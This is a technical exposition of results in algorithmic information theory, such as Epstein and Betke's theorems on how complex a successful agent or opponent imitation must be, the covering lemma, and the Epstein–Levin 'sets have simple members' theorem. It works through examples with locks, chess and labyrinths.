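The agent gets almost no information from the copying opponent because the game is easy to describe without knowing the opponent's rule. It gets none from the coin-tossing opponent because knowing that opponent's rule doesn't help to describe the game. The opponent with the list can produce the same record as the one with the coin, so nobody could tell from the record alone whether it contains 1,000 bits about the opponent or none. I(x:E|A) measures the information in the record, which the agent may not be able to recognise, remember or use.

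How much a player learns also depends on how typical the game is for that player. The randomness deficiency of a record x in a set S is

δ(x|S) = log |S| − K(x|S),

where |S| is the number of records in S. Stating a record's place in the list of S takes log |S| bits, so the deficiency is the number of bits that a shorter description saves. As Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, show by the usual count of short programs, the share of records in S with a deficiency above β is less than 2^(−β). A record with a deficiency near zero has every simple property that the great majority of S has. There is then no way to refute the claim that somebody drew it from S at random.

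If both players are deterministic, knowing both rules determines the game, so K(x|A,E) is about zero and

I(x:E|A) + δ(x|A) = log |A|,

up to a constant. The same holds with the players exchanged. If their sets are the same size, the player who finds the game more typical therefore learns more from it.

In Epstein and Betke's example, Anatoly tricks Boris with a King's Gambit. The moves are very familiar to Anatoly, and Boris always gives the most obvious reply. Suppose that each player's set allows 2^200 games, roughly the number for 40 moves with around 30 choices each. Boris's replies might take only 20 bits to describe to someone who knows how Anatoly plays. Anatoly then receives 20 bits about Boris, and the game's deficiency in Anatoly's set is 180. If Anatoly's moves take 150 bits to describe to someone who knows how Boris plays, Boris receives 150 bits about Anatoly, with a deficiency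 of 50, so he learns more from the game than Anatoly does.

### What all possible games could reveal

A single game follows one line of play. To measure what A could learn from every game that it might play with E, Epstein and Betke use the whole intersection A∩E. Somebody who has both sets can compute the intersection, so knowing E leaves nothing in it to describe. The information that A receives about E is then

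R(E|A) = K(A∩E|A).

The capacity of A is the largest possible value. The intersection is a subset of A, so one bit per record in A is enough to specify it, and the capacity is |A| bits. For the agent that always plays rock for two rounds, this is nine bits. In chess, Boris uses many openings as Black, while another player, Bill, uses only the Sicilian Defence. Boris has the larger capacity because his set contains more games. Bill's games can't reveal how an opponent would respond to a defence he never plays.

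The definition of randomness deficiency carries over from records to sets of records:

δ(A∩E|A) = |A| − K(A∩E|A).

The information received and the deficiency therefore add up to the capacity. Epstein and Betke apply this to Bob, who only moves his knight back and forth. Given Anatoly's set, a short program can pick out all the games in which Black does this, so the deficiency is almost as large as Anatoly's capacity and Anatoly receives very little information. Boris uses a range of strategies that Anatoly doesn't know, so Anatoly's possible games with him have a lower deficiency and contain more information.

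Anatoly learns little from Bob because Bob's whole rule takes only a few dozen bits, all of which the games may well reveal. A∩E can be computed from A and E, so R(E|A) cannot exceed K(E|A) by more than a constant. The same limit applies to an opponent who plays by the digits of pi, even if its moves look unpredictable.

Epstein and Betke say that Bob learns a lot from Anatoly, receiving about as much information as his capacity allows, but this would require an extraordinarily complex Anatoly. With about 30 legal moves a turn, White can play ten moves in roughly 600 trillion ways, so Bob's capacity after ten moves is about 600 trillion bits. He cannot receive more than K(A) bits about Anatoly, and a 100-megabyte chess program is only 800 million bits long. Capacity is a valid limit, but it is far above what players with programs of ordinary size could learn.

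### Reconstructing an opponent from one game

Suppose somebody knows A and has one record x of a game between A and E. Theorem 2 in Epstein and Betke's paper concerns how complex a player must be to have taken E's part in that game. The candidates come from a player space, which is a set of players that itself has a short description, such as all deterministic players. If E belongs to the player space, then so does an imitation E′ for which

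- x is in E′, so E′ could have played the same game with A;
- K(E′|A) ≤ I(x:E|A), up to the error terms;
- K(E′|A,x) is zero, up to the error terms.

The error terms are of order log K(E|A) + log n, where n is the length of the record. The proof counts the players that could have produced the game:

1. Let r be K(E|A). Let N be the number of players in the player space whose sets contain x and whose complexity given A is at most r. E is one of them.
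2. Somebody who has A and x can list these players by running all programs of up to r bits and keeping those that print a suitable set. E's place in the list identifies it, so K(E|A,x) is at most about log N.
3. By Vereshchagin and Vitányi's covering lemma, a record that belongs to N sets of complexity at most r also belongs to one of complexity about r − log N. This set is E′.
4. It follows that K(E′|A) is at most about K(E|A) − K(E|A,x). This is the information about E in the game, and by the symmetry of mutual information it equals I(x:E|A).
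5. Choose the simplest E′ that works. If A and x left many of its bits undetermined, the same argument with E′ in place of E would produce an even simpler player. That is a contradiction, so K(E′|A,x) must be close to zero.

For example, suppose E takes a million bits to describe given A, and about 2^999,800 players of at most that complexity could have played the game. The game then contains about 200 bits of information about E, and one of those players can be described in about 200 bits. Epstein and Betke bound the complexity of a successful agent with the same kind of argument, using the whole environment in place of the single record.

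Epstein describes the theorem as a rearrangement of one by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, who were studying lossy compression. In their setting, x is a piece of data, such as a sound file, and each set contains all the data that one compressed version could represent. Epstein and Betke replaced the data with a game and the sets with players, and supplied A as additional information throughout.

If both players are deterministic, the result is unsurprising, because an imitation of E can replay E's moves from the record and ignore A's moves. This takes about K(x|A) bits, which is also about I(x:E|A), because the two players together determine the game.

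The theorem adds more when the opponent uses chance, because a replay would then have to contain the results of all the opponent's coin tosses. In Epstein and Betke's chess example, Anatoly and Boris use a random string of K(x|A,E) bits to help choose their moves. The theorem shows that an impersonator of Boris could have played the same game without that string.

The source of the saving is easier to see if the opponent in the game of 1,000 rounds chooses two bits in each round. It takes the first bit from a fixed list of 1,000 coin flips and tosses a new coin for the second. The agent still always plays 0. Describing the game to somebody who knows A takes about 2,000 bits, and knowing E saves the 1,000 bits of the list. A replay takes 2,000 bits, but an imitation that contains the list and doesn't specify the second bit takes about 1,000.

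The theorem is trivially true if the player space includes a player that permits every move, because that player could have taken part in any game and its description needs little more than the length of the game. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's version avoids this by requiring the new set to be about as large as the original. Epstein and Betke's version has no such condition, but restricting the player space can serve the same purpose. In the example, the space could contain only players that leave two of the four moves open in each round.

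### How the imitation can differ from the original

Even with that restriction, the imitation need not follow the opponent's rule. The opponent sets the first bit of each move by its rule and the second by a coin toss. The imitation could instead choose the first bit at random and copy the second from the record. This player also takes about 1,000 bits to describe and could have produced the same game.

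Choosing the simplest set can separate the rule from the random part when the rule is much simpler. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, among sets of a given size, the simplest one that contains x also has nearly the lowest randomness deficiency, so x is about as typical of it as of the set that x came from. They illustrate this with a picture of a cross with artificial noise added. With a practical compressor, an exact description of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits, but the best approximation of about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels, because the cross is much easier to describe than the noise. In the game of 1,000 rounds, the list and the coin tosses are equally complex, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the correct imitation.

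The imitation can also differ from the original in any situation that did not arise. Suppose the opponent has a separate list for each round in which the agent might first play 1, and follows that round's list for the rest of the game. These lists add about 500,000 bits to its complexity, but the agent never plays 1, so the record contains nothing about them. An imitation of about 1,000 bits still exists, and it may do anything once an agent plays 1. Likewise, an impersonator that reproduces Boris's win against Anatoly may lose to every other player, or to Anatoly if he changes one move. A record of a longer match would exclude more imitations, but only those that behave differently in situations that arose during the match.

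Epstein and Betke write that Anatoly can "construct" the impersonator from the game and a small number of extra bits. The theorem shows that these bits exist, but not how Anatoly could obtain them from the game. Since Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, no general method can find the simplest player that fits.

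## Why need a good agent be no more complex than the information it shares with its environment?

In their Theorem 3, Epstein and Betke extend the argument about imitating an opponent from a single game to a whole environment. Suppose that agent A succeeds in environment E, so that at least one of A's possible interactions is also among E's successful records. Suppose also that A belongs to a player space P, such as all deterministic agents with a given horizon. Then P contains an agent A′ that also succeeds in E and for which

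K(A′) ≤ I(A:E) + O(log K(A) + log Kt(E) + K(P)).

The main term, I(A:E) = K(A) − K(A|E), is the information the original agent shares with the environment. Kt(E) is the Levin complexity of E, which also counts the logarithm of the running time. K(P) is the length of the shortest description of the player space. The O stands for an unspecified constant multiple of the sum in brackets. A may contain any amount of information unrelated to E, but the theorem guarantees that some agent in P succeeds without it.

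### A lock that accepts many codes

Suppose the environment is a lock. The agent enters a 1,000-bit code, one bit per cycle, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the lock opens. The lock's rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and accepts one code in 1,024, so 2^990 codes open the lock. Agent A always enters the same one of these codes, which somebody picked at random.

K(A) is about 1,000 bits. Someone who has the lock's rule can list all the codes that open it, and specifying the place of A's code in that list takes 990 bits. K(A|E) is therefore about 990 bits, and I(A:E) is about 10 bits.

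If the rule mixes the bits thoroughly, changing any one of the 1,000 bits will almost always spoil the code, so none is superfluous in the ordinary sense. Yet by Theorem 3, a code with a Kolmogorov complexity of about 10 bits, plus the error terms, also opens the lock. The numbers from 0 to 8,191, padded with zeros to 1,000 bits, are all simple codes. Specifying one of them takes 13 bits, plus a few dozen for the instruction to pad it. If the rule treats these codes like any others, the chance that none of them opens the lock is about one in 3,000.

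If somebody designed a lock to reject small numbers, another list of simple codes, such as the same numbers with every digit repeated, would probably contain one that works. To reject the codes on every such list, the lock would need a rule made for that purpose. The proof of Theorem 3 makes this precise.

### Two easier bounds

Two other limits on the simplest successful agent need almost no proof. It can't be more complex than A, because A succeeds. It also can't be much more complex than the environment, by a search like the one behind Hernández-Orallo's bound on best-policy difficulty. Here the search goes through the agents in P until one succeeds in E, which gives

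K(A′) ≤ K(E) + K(P) + c,

where c is the length of the search routine. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* contains the corresponding result for prediction: some predictor for any computable sequence need not be significantly more complex than the sequence. The same paper also describes a very simple predictor that learns every sequence that ends in nothing but zeros, however complex its beginning.

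Since I(A:E) can't exceed K(A) or K(E) by more than the error terms, Theorem 3 is at least as good as the two easier bounds, apart from those terms. The size of the improvement depends on the case. The table gives approximate values in bits.

| Environment | Agent A | K(A) | K(E) | I(A:E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that accepts one code in 1,024 | Enters a random code that works | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
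| Lock that accepts a single random code | Enters that code | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Record of a million coin flips, with a reward for repeating each | Copies what it sees | a few dozen | 1,000,000 | at most a few dozen |
| Lock that accepts one code in 1,024 | Enters a random code that works, and would recite the lock's rule if asked | 5,990 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The bound improves on both easier bounds when A contains a lot of information unrelated to E, and E contains a lot that doesn't matter for success. The first lock is an example. If only one random code works, the bound gives no improvement. For the coin flips, A's own complexity is already a good bound.

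In the last row, A shares 5,000 bits with the lock but never uses them. Theorem 3 gives a bound for this agent that is no better than the one from the search through P, but it gives a 10-bit bound when applied to the agent that only enters a random working code. The theorem holds for every successful A, so the best bound comes from the successful agent that shares the least information with E.

### Counting the agents that succeed

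In a smaller example, there are 2^20 agents, about a million, each with its own 20-bit description. In environment E, 2^12 = 4,096 of them succeed. Someone who has E can list the successful agents and pick one with 12 bits instead of 20. For a typical successful agent A, K(A|E) is therefore about 12 bits and I(A:E) is about 20 − 12 = 8 bits.

Now keep each of the million agents with probability 8/2^12, or 1 in 512, and discard the rest. The expected number that remain is 2^20 × 8/2^12 = 2^11 = 2,048. The probability that all 4,096 successful agents are among those discarded is

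(1 − 8/2^12)^(2^12) < e^(−8) ≈ 0.00034.

Suppose there are 1,000 environments like E, each with its own 4,096 successful agents. The probability that at least one environment loses all its successful agents is below 1,000 × 0.00034 = 0.34, so the probability that every environment keeps at least one is above 0.66. The probability that no more than 2,048 agents remain is at least 0.5. These last two probabilities add up to more than 1, so some selection has both properties.

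Once the members of such a selection are numbered, an 11-bit number identifies an agent that succeeds in each of the 1,000 environments, with the number depending on the environment. The selection itself is the same for every environment. It needs only a short description, because a program given the agents and the 1,000 environments can try all selections in order until it finds a suitable one.

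The number has 11 bits instead of 8 because the selection has to cover 1,000 environments, which adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Covering many more environments adds only a few more bits. For a million environments, keeping each agent with probability 15/2^12 is enough, which leaves about 3,840 agents and a 12-bit number. For 2^1000 environments, the same calculation gives 18 bits. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of environments.

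The saving disappears if any set of 4,096 agents could be the successful ones in some environment. A selection that included a successful agent for every environment could then leave out at most 4,095 agents, so its members would still need 20-bit numbers, even though I(A:E) would be about 8. Most environments with such an arbitrary list of winners take almost 39,000 bits to describe. The logarithm of 39,000 is about 15, so an error term of that size can account for the 12-bit difference between 20 and 8.

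### The covering lemma

In the example, the full list of agents was available before anyone chose among them. For Kolmogorov complexity, the choice has to work while the list is still growing, because a program that runs all the descriptions can never determine whether another will still halt.

The covering lemma of Vereshchagin and Vitányi solves this problem. It concerns a family of sets of n-bit strings. If a string x belongs to at least 2^m of these sets that each have complexity below k, then x also belongs to a set in the family whose complexity is at most k − m, up to error terms of order log n + log k + log m plus the complexity of the family.

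The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice produces sets one at a time, fewer than 2^k in total. After each of her moves, Bob may mark any of the sets produced so far. He loses if, after one of his moves, some string belongs to 2^m of Alice's sets but to none that he has marked. He could avoid this by marking everything, but he also loses if he marks more than

2^(k−m+1) × (n+1) ln 2

sets. Suppose Bob marks each new set with probability p = (n+1) ln 2 / 2^m.

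1. The probability that a particular string has appeared in 2^m sets without Bob marking any of them is at most (1 − p)^(2^m), which is less than e^(−(n+1) ln 2) = 2^(−n−1).
2. There are 2^n strings, so the probability that this happens to any of them is below one half.
3. Bob marks at most p × 2^k sets on average, so he exceeds twice that number, which is his limit, with probability below one half.
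4. Whatever strategy Alice follows, Bob therefore has some chance of avoiding both ways to lose.

The game is finite and neither player has hidden information, so one of them must have a winning strategy. Alice has none, because any strategy she chooses can lose to random marking. Bob therefore has a winning strategy that doesn't depend on chance, and a program given n, k and m can find it by brute force. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) uses the same game to prove a version of the lemma that also preserves the size of the set, with an error of order log n in both complexity and log-size.

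To apply the game, we have Alice play the sets in the family with complexity below k, in the order in which their programs halt. Bob also marks sets in a definite order, so a marked set can be described by its place in that order, using about k − m + log n bits. The unpredictable delays between Alice's moves don't matter, because Bob's reply depends only on her moves so far.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi also give an explicit strategy. After Alice's move number t, Bob looks at the most recent block of 2^j sets, where 2^j is the largest power of two that divides t. He considers the strings that occur in at least 2^m/k sets of this block, and repeatedly marks the set that contains the most uncovered strings until he has covered them all. The first t moves split into at most k such blocks, one for each power of two in the binary expansion of t. A string that has occurred in 2^m sets must therefore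 have occurred at least 2^m/k times in one of the blocks, so Bob has already covered it. This strategy needs about 2^(k−m) × k² × n marks. The additional factor adds only about 2 log k bits to the index.

### From covered strings to successful agents

Epstein and Betke's main idea is to let the environment take the place of the string. Each agent then corresponds to the set of environments in which it succeeds, so a successful agent is a kind of partial description of its environment. Write r for K(A) and h for Kt(E). The proof goes as follows:

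1. List all environments with a Levin complexity of at most h. There are fewer than 2^(h+1) of them, and a program can complete the list by running every description of up to h bits for at most 2^h steps. E is on the list.
2. For each agent S in P, let λ(S) be the set of listed environments in which S succeeds. S succeeds in E exactly when E belongs to λ(S).
3. Let N be the number of agents in P that have complexity at most r and succeed in E. A is one of them. Someone who has E can list them as they appear, so K(A|E) is at most log N, up to the error terms.
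4. E belongs to λ(S) for N different agents S. By the covering lemma, it also belongs to a set F in the same family with complexity about r − log N.
5. A search through P finds the first agent A′ for which λ(A′) = F. Since E belongs to F, A′ succeeds in E.
6. K(A′) is then at most r − log N, which is at most K(A) − K(A|E) = I(A:E), again up to the error terms.

Two agents may succeed in exactly the same environments, so there may be fewer than N different sets in step 4. The argument still holds because Alice may produce the same set more than once in the marking game, and each repetition counts.

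Unlike the example of a million agents, the full proof deals with a list of agents that is never certain to be complete. It also covers about 2^h environments instead of 1,000, which adds about log h bits.

### How large are the error terms?

For the lock with the 5,000-bit rule, log K(A) is about 10 bits. A program that tests all 2^1000 codes takes a little over 2^1000 steps, so Kt(E) is about 6,000 and its logarithm about 13. Describing the player space, "all codes of 1,000 bits", takes a few dozen bits. The theorem multiplies the sum of these terms by a constant that nobody has stated, so it might guarantee little for a 1,000-bit code, but it becomes more useful as codes get longer. If codes have a million bits, one in 1,024 works, and the rule is of similar length, the two logarithms are still only about 20 bits each.

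K(P) appears in the bound without a logarithm, so an elaborate restriction on the agents raises the bound substantially. If P contains only agents built to a design that takes 50,000 bits to describe, the bound can't be much less than 50,000 bits. But P can't be unrestricted, because a player that permits every move would make the theorem trivially true, as with imitations of an opponent.

The term log Kt(E) is small for most environments people would write down, but it can be as large as the record of the interaction. If interactions are recorded in n bits, a program can contain the complete list of successful records. There are at most 2^n of these, so log Kt(E) is never much more than n. But an error of n bits would make the theorem useless in a deterministic environment, because a program that replays the successful actions already needs at most about n bits.

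This worst case does occur. An example is a lock that opens exactly for the 1,000-bit codes whose complexity is above 990 bits. Epstein (2022) uses sets of this kind as an example in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*. More than 99.9 per cent of codes open the lock. Because the rule excludes so few, the information a typical one shares with the lock, I(A:E), is at most a few dozen bits. Yet every agent that opens the lock has a complexity above 990 bits, so the error terms must account for a difference of more than 900 bits.

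Such a rule exists for each length, although no general program can compute complexity. Given the number of programs of up to 990 bits that halt, one can run them all until that many have halted, collect their outputs, and accept every code that is not among them. The number takes about 990 bits to write down, but the computation takes an enormous amount of time. K(E) is therefore at most about 1,000 bits, while Kt(E) must be exponentially larger, because log Kt(E) is the only error term that can account for the difference.

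K(E) cannot replace Kt(E) in the error terms, though Epstein and Betke suggested that a stronger covering lemma might allow it. The proof uses Levin complexity to finish the list of environments in step 1. An unfinished list would be enough if the lemma worked while both the sets and their members were still appearing. The replacement fails for the lock for complex codes, because with K(E) all the error terms for codes of n bits would be of order log n, but the simplest code that opens the lock has a complexity of almost n bits.

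Epstein later proved a version that takes a different quantity into account. For an agent A that is certain to win a game against a deterministic environment E, there is a deterministic winner A′ with

K(A′) ≤ I(A:E) + I(E:H),

up to an error of the order of the logarithm of the right-hand side. H is the halting sequence, the infinite string whose bits record which programs halt. K(A) and the running time of E no longer appear. For the lock that accepts only complex codes, I(E:H) is close to 1,000 bits, as it must be. Epstein regards such environments as exotic and expects the term to be negligible elsewhere. His version also covers agents that win only with some probability, at an additional cost.

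### When many agents succeed

The proof uses A mainly to show that there must be many other successful agents. If we know this already, we don't need I(A:E). Epstein and Betke's Theorem 4 starts from 2^k agents in P, each of complexity at most r, that all succeed in E. It also requires that each has at most c records in common with E's set. P then contains an agent A′ that succeeds in E, also has at most c records in common with it, and satisfies

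K(A′) ≤ r − k + O(log Kt(E) + log c + log k + log r + K(P)).

The number of common records, c, measures how many ways a successful encounter could go. It is 1 if the agents and the environment are deterministic. Theorem 4 limits this number, and a player that permits every move usually has too many records in common with E to qualify. Theorem 3 sets no such limit, so its new agent may allow more ways for a successful encounter to go than the old one did.

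The result resembles the one for strings, where if 2^k programs of length L all print x, then some program of about L − k bits also prints x. But the agents in Theorem 4 need not behave alike, as long as they all succeed in E.

Epstein and Betke illustrate the theorem with Magnus, who plays against 2^k young chess players and loses to every one of them. If each player has complexity at most r, some player of complexity about r − k also beats him. But with actual opponents, the reduction is tiny. If a billion players beat Magnus and each takes 10,000 bits to describe, k is 30 and the new player takes 9,970 bits, before the error terms. The bound becomes strong when 2^k includes all the players that could beat him, not only actual opponents. For the lock that accepts one code in 1,024, r is 1,000 and k is 990, which again leaves 10 bits.

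There are at most about 2^r agents of complexity up to r, so r − k is roughly the number of times you would have to halve that set to be left with only as many agents as succeed. If one in a thousand succeeds, r − k is about 10, whether r is a thousand or a billion. The main term therefore depends only on how rare success is among these agents. In this result too, Epstein's later paper replaces the term log Kt(E) with the information that E shares with the halting sequence.

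### Does information limit an agent's complexity?

Theorem 3 limits the complexity of only the simplest successful agent in P. Other successful agents can be more complex than the information they share with their environments. For example, an agent that opens the lock and would recite a million random digits if asked is successful, but its complexity is more than three million bits.

It also doesn't follow that A would still work without the unrelated information in its program. A′ is an agent that Bob marks in the game, and it only needs to resemble A in succeeding in E. For example, a random code that opens the lock has no removable part, and the small number that also opens the lock isn't an abbreviation of that code.

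Applying the theorem to the simplest successful agent, A*, gives K(A*) ≤ I(A*:E) = K(A*) − K(A*|E), up to the error terms, so K(A*|E) must be close to zero. Apart from those terms, A* contains nothing that someone couldn't work out from E. Similarly, Vereshchagin and Vitányi concluded that in lossy compression, a compressed version chosen to share as little information as possible with the data can't be much shorter than the simplest version of the same quality.

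This information need not be a model of the environment, or anything a person would recognise as knowledge. If the smallest number that opens the lock is 700, its 10 bits count as information about the lock, because anyone who has the rule can find the number by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Someone who saw only 700 would learn almost nothing about how the lock works.

The theorem also provides no practical way to find A′. About one in 2^I(A:E) agents like A succeeds, so a random search needs about 2^I(A:E) attempts. That is about a thousand attempts for 10 bits of shared information and about 10^60 for 200 bits. This count is close to Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty, which is the number of random draws needed to find a good policy. Bob's list of marked agents doesn't help, because building it would require running every program of up to K(A) bits, and many of those programs never halt.

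For the same reason, A′ may be simple only if we ignore computation time. Its short description amounts to "the agent that Bob marks at move number i". To turn that description into a working agent, a program has to simulate the marking game, including all the environments up to Levin complexity h. If we limited the time for this, the bound could fail. Epstein obtained time-limited results for repeated zero-sum games against opponents that run in polynomial time, but they depend on an unproved assumption about computational complexity. He notes that the method doesn't extend to arbitrary games.

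Finally, A′ keeps only the kind of success used to define E's set. Suppose A is a strong chess program, and Magnus is deterministic and loses to it in 40 moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a list of A's moves takes 40 × log₂ 30, or roughly 200 bits. An agent that plays this list beats Magnus but may lose to everybody else. If Magnus plays at random, A′ may beat even him only by luck, like the agent that answers "heads" to all 20 coin tosses.

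A more demanding environment can exclude such agents. Let E consist of 1,000 deterministic opponents, one after another, and suppose the reward threshold is so high that an agent must beat all of them to succeed. A list of moves would take about 200,000 bits. An agent that searches the game exhaustively needs perhaps a few thousand bits, and it also succeeds if this search beats all 1,000 opponents, although no computer could finish the search. Adding more opponents that lose to this search hardly raises the agent's complexity.

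## When does a randomised agent that sometimes wins imply a simple one that always wins?

Theorem 3 assumes an agent that already succeeds. Epstein's later results require only an agent that succeeds occasionally, such as one that picks its actions by tossing coins and wins one game in 1,024. If the environment is deterministic, some deterministic agent wins every time, and its complexity is about 10 bits, plus further terms. This follows from a theorem about sets of strings that Epstein proved with Leonid Levin.

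### Sets with simple members

*Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) begins with a puzzle about Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations. The universal prior m gives a simple string more weight than a complicated one. But there are far more complicated strings, so together they could outweigh the simple ones. Suppose 2^990 strings fit the observations, each with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Their combined weight is about 2^(−10), but the simplest has a weight of only about 2^(−1000), so there is little reason to bet on it.

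The theorem rules this out for ordinary sets. If D is a finite set and m(D) is the total weight of its members, then the simplest member x satisfies

K(x) ≤ log(1/m(D)) + I(D:H),

up to an error of the order of the logarithm of the right-hand side. H is again the halting sequence, and I(D:H) is the information that D shares with it. An ordinary set with a weight of 2^(−10) therefore contains a string of about 10 bits. The set of 2^990 complicated strings can exist only if it shares about 990 bits with H.

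The proof first deals with sets that are typical of some simple probability distribution Q over sets, which Kolmogorov called stochastic. Suppose the universal prior gives every set Q can produce a weight of at least 1/1,024, and suppose 10,240 strings are drawn at random from that prior. The chance that they all miss a particular set is at most (1 − 1/1,024)^10,240, which is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. So there is a list of 10,240 strings for which the missed sets have a total probability under Q of at most one in 22,000. If D were one of the missed sets, it could be described in about 14 bits fewer than a typical set needs. Since D is typical, the list must contain one of its members, and that member's position on the list takes about 13 bits to state. A slightly less typical D needs a longer list, which adds only a few bits.

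No program can compute the universal prior, so the list has to grow as more programs halt. Epstein and Levin divide the programs into equal blocks and pick one output from each block in turn. They also give every set a score, which grows while the list contains none of the set's members and drops to zero once it contains one. A random pick doesn't raise the average score, so at least one definite pick doesn't raise it either. Replacing a random choice with a definite one is called derandomisation. Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin used a two-player game like the one behind the covering lemma to give a different proof in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012).

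That leaves the sets that are not typical of any simple distribution. The shortest program for such a set has two parts. The first limits how long the computation may run, and the second picks the set from what programs can produce within that limit. The first part also describes a distribution of which the set is typical, and since no such distribution is simple, the first part must be long. But anyone who has H can compute the first part from its length alone. H therefore shortens the description of the set by almost the length of the first part, so the set shares about that many bits with H.

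### Why the exceptions count as exotic

The lock that accepts only complex codes is one such exception, because its codes have a large total weight but none of them is simple. One sentence can define this set, but the definition does not give a procedure for producing it. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, claims that no natural or artificial process can generate a set with much information about H.

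The claim relies on the rule that processing does not create information. Epstein (2022), in *22 Examples of Solution Compression via Derandomization*, proves that the rule also holds for the halting sequence H, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) has a similar result that covers randomised procedures. If a 500-bit program builds an environment from a million coin flips, the environment will almost certainly share at most about 500 bits with H.

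These theorems cover computation. For physical environments, Epstein relies on Levin's Independence Postulate, an informational counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis that a program can do whatever any mechanical procedure can. Like that thesis, the postulate has no mathematical proof. The information term is also "negligible" only relative to a large environment. A 500-bit program could have a few hundred bits about H built into it, although its author could only have put them there by luck.

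Sets can also lack simple members because they are small. A set that contains only one string of 1,000 coin flips has a weight of about 2^(−1000), so the theorem doesn't guarantee a simple member. Epstein and Levin combine the two cases in a set D, which contains every incompressible 1,000-bit string that begins with a fixed sequence of 300 coin flips. Each member has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The set's small weight accounts for 300 of those bits, and its information about H accounts for the other 700. The two terms in the theorem add up to the complexity of the members, so neither can be dropped.

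### From a chance of winning to a winner

In derandomisation, one shows that a random candidate solves a problem with some probability p, then concludes that a simple solution exists. Epstein applies this method to 22 problems, most of which are not games. In one of them, each condition in a list rules out one combination of k yes-or-no choices. If there are a million conditions on k = 20 choices each, and none shares a choice with more than about 385,000 others, random choices satisfy every condition with a probability above 7 per cent. This probability adds less than 4 bits to the complexity of the simplest solution, although there may be a million choices to make.

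For agents, Epstein considers games in which the environment either answers each action with a number or ends the game, which counts as a win for the agent. The game may also go on forever. Suppose that a randomised agent A wins against a deterministic environment E with probability at least p, and that both are computable. Then some deterministic agent A′ also wins against E, and

K(A′) ≤ K(A) + log(1/p) + I((A,E):H),

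up to an error of the order of the logarithm of the right-hand side.

Some deterministic agent wins, since it can repeat the actions from a game that A won. A record of those actions may be very long, but the theorem limits the complexity of the simplest deterministic agent that wins. The proof represents each deterministic agent as a string that lists its action in each possible situation. The randomised agent A is then a probability distribution over such strings, and the winning strings have a total probability of at least p. Their total weight under the universal prior is at least about p × 2^(−K(A)), because the prior gives any set of strings at least about 2^(−K(A)) times the probability that A gives it. The theorem about sets then implies that one of the winning strings is simple. A win takes only finitely many moves, so the string can end after the last situation that matters.

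Epstein illustrates the theorem with a blindfolded hero in a labyrinth. In each room, a minotaur tells the hero how many corridors lead out. The hero names a number, and the minotaur takes him down the corridor that the minotaur has assigned that number. The assignment may depend on all the hero's earlier choices, so the hero can't learn the way by returning to a room.

Suppose that the labyrinth has 1,024 corridors, two of which lead to the room with the exit. If the hero names numbers at random, he is equally likely to take each corridor out of a room, whatever the assignment, so his path is a random walk. After enough moves, the probability that he is in a particular room is normally close to that room's share of all corridor ends. The exit room has two of the 2,048 ends, so he is there with a probability of about 1/1,024.

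Since log 1,024 = 10, some fixed strategy leads him to the exit and has a complexity of about 10 bits, plus a few dozen bits for the program "name a number at random", the information that the labyrinth and the minotaur share with H, and the logarithmic error. If the walk takes 100,000 moves with three corridors to choose from each time, a plain list of the choices would take about 158,000 bits.

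Programmers do something similar when they replace coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a starting number, or seed, into a long random-looking sequence. If each seed has about one chance in 1,024 of winning, somebody who can restart the labyrinth should find a winning seed after about a thousand attempts. That seed takes about 10 bits to state. This works only if the minotaur's assignments don't happen to defeat the generator's sequences. The theorem holds without this assumption, but it doesn't give a way to find the strategy.

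The hero can also improve its chances without winning every time. Another theorem in the same paper implies that about 4 bits, plus the further terms, are enough for a randomised strategy that wins one game in 64 instead of one in 1,024. Each additional bit roughly doubles the chance of winning.

A similar argument covers games with scores. Suppose the environment gives penalties, the game is certain to end, and A's expected penalty is below 50. Then A's penalty is below 100 at least half the time, because otherwise the average would be 50 or more. If we count a penalty below 100 as a win, A's probability p of winning is at least one half, so it adds at most one bit to the complexity of a deterministic agent that always stays below 100.

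### When the environment also uses chance

If the minotaur assigns the numbers at random, no hero may be able to reach the exit every time. Epstein's theorem for random environments therefore promises less. If A wins with a probability above 2^(−s), there is a deterministic agent that wins with a probability above 2^(−s−1) and has complexity at most

K(A) + 2s + I((A,E):H),

again up to a logarithmic error. A hero with slightly more than one chance in 1,024 can be replaced by a deterministic one with about 20 bits, plus the other terms, and more than one chance in 2,048. Unlike Epstein and Betke's construction, this theorem doesn't count an agent as successful merely because it could get lucky.

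The factor of 2 appears to come from the proof. Epstein draws about 2^(2s) deterministic agents at random and shows that their average chance of winning is almost certainly high enough, so at least one of them is good enough. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs that many samples to detect a small average. The multiplicative Chernoff bound needs only about 2^s, which would reduce the 2s in the theorem to s.

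### Even-odds

In the game of even-odds, the agent and the environment each choose 0 or 1 in every round. The agent gains a point if the sum is odd and loses a point if it is even. The environment may base its choice on the agent's earlier moves, but must commit to it before the agent's current move.

An agent that tosses a coin has an even chance of winning each round. Over N rounds, its score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √N, so it reaches √N with a probability of about 16 per cent. For 10,000 rounds, √N is 100, which means winning 5,050 rounds and losing 4,950. The term log(1/0.16) adds less than 3 bits to the bound on the deterministic agent's complexity. Epstein concludes that if N is large enough, every deterministic environment has a deterministic opponent that scores √N and whose complexity is at most about I(E:H). If the environment uses chance, a deterministic agent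 of similar complexity reaches that score with a probability above 1/6.5.

The agent depends on the environment, and no single deterministic agent can beat every environment. For example, an agent that always plays 0 loses every round to an environment that also always plays 0.

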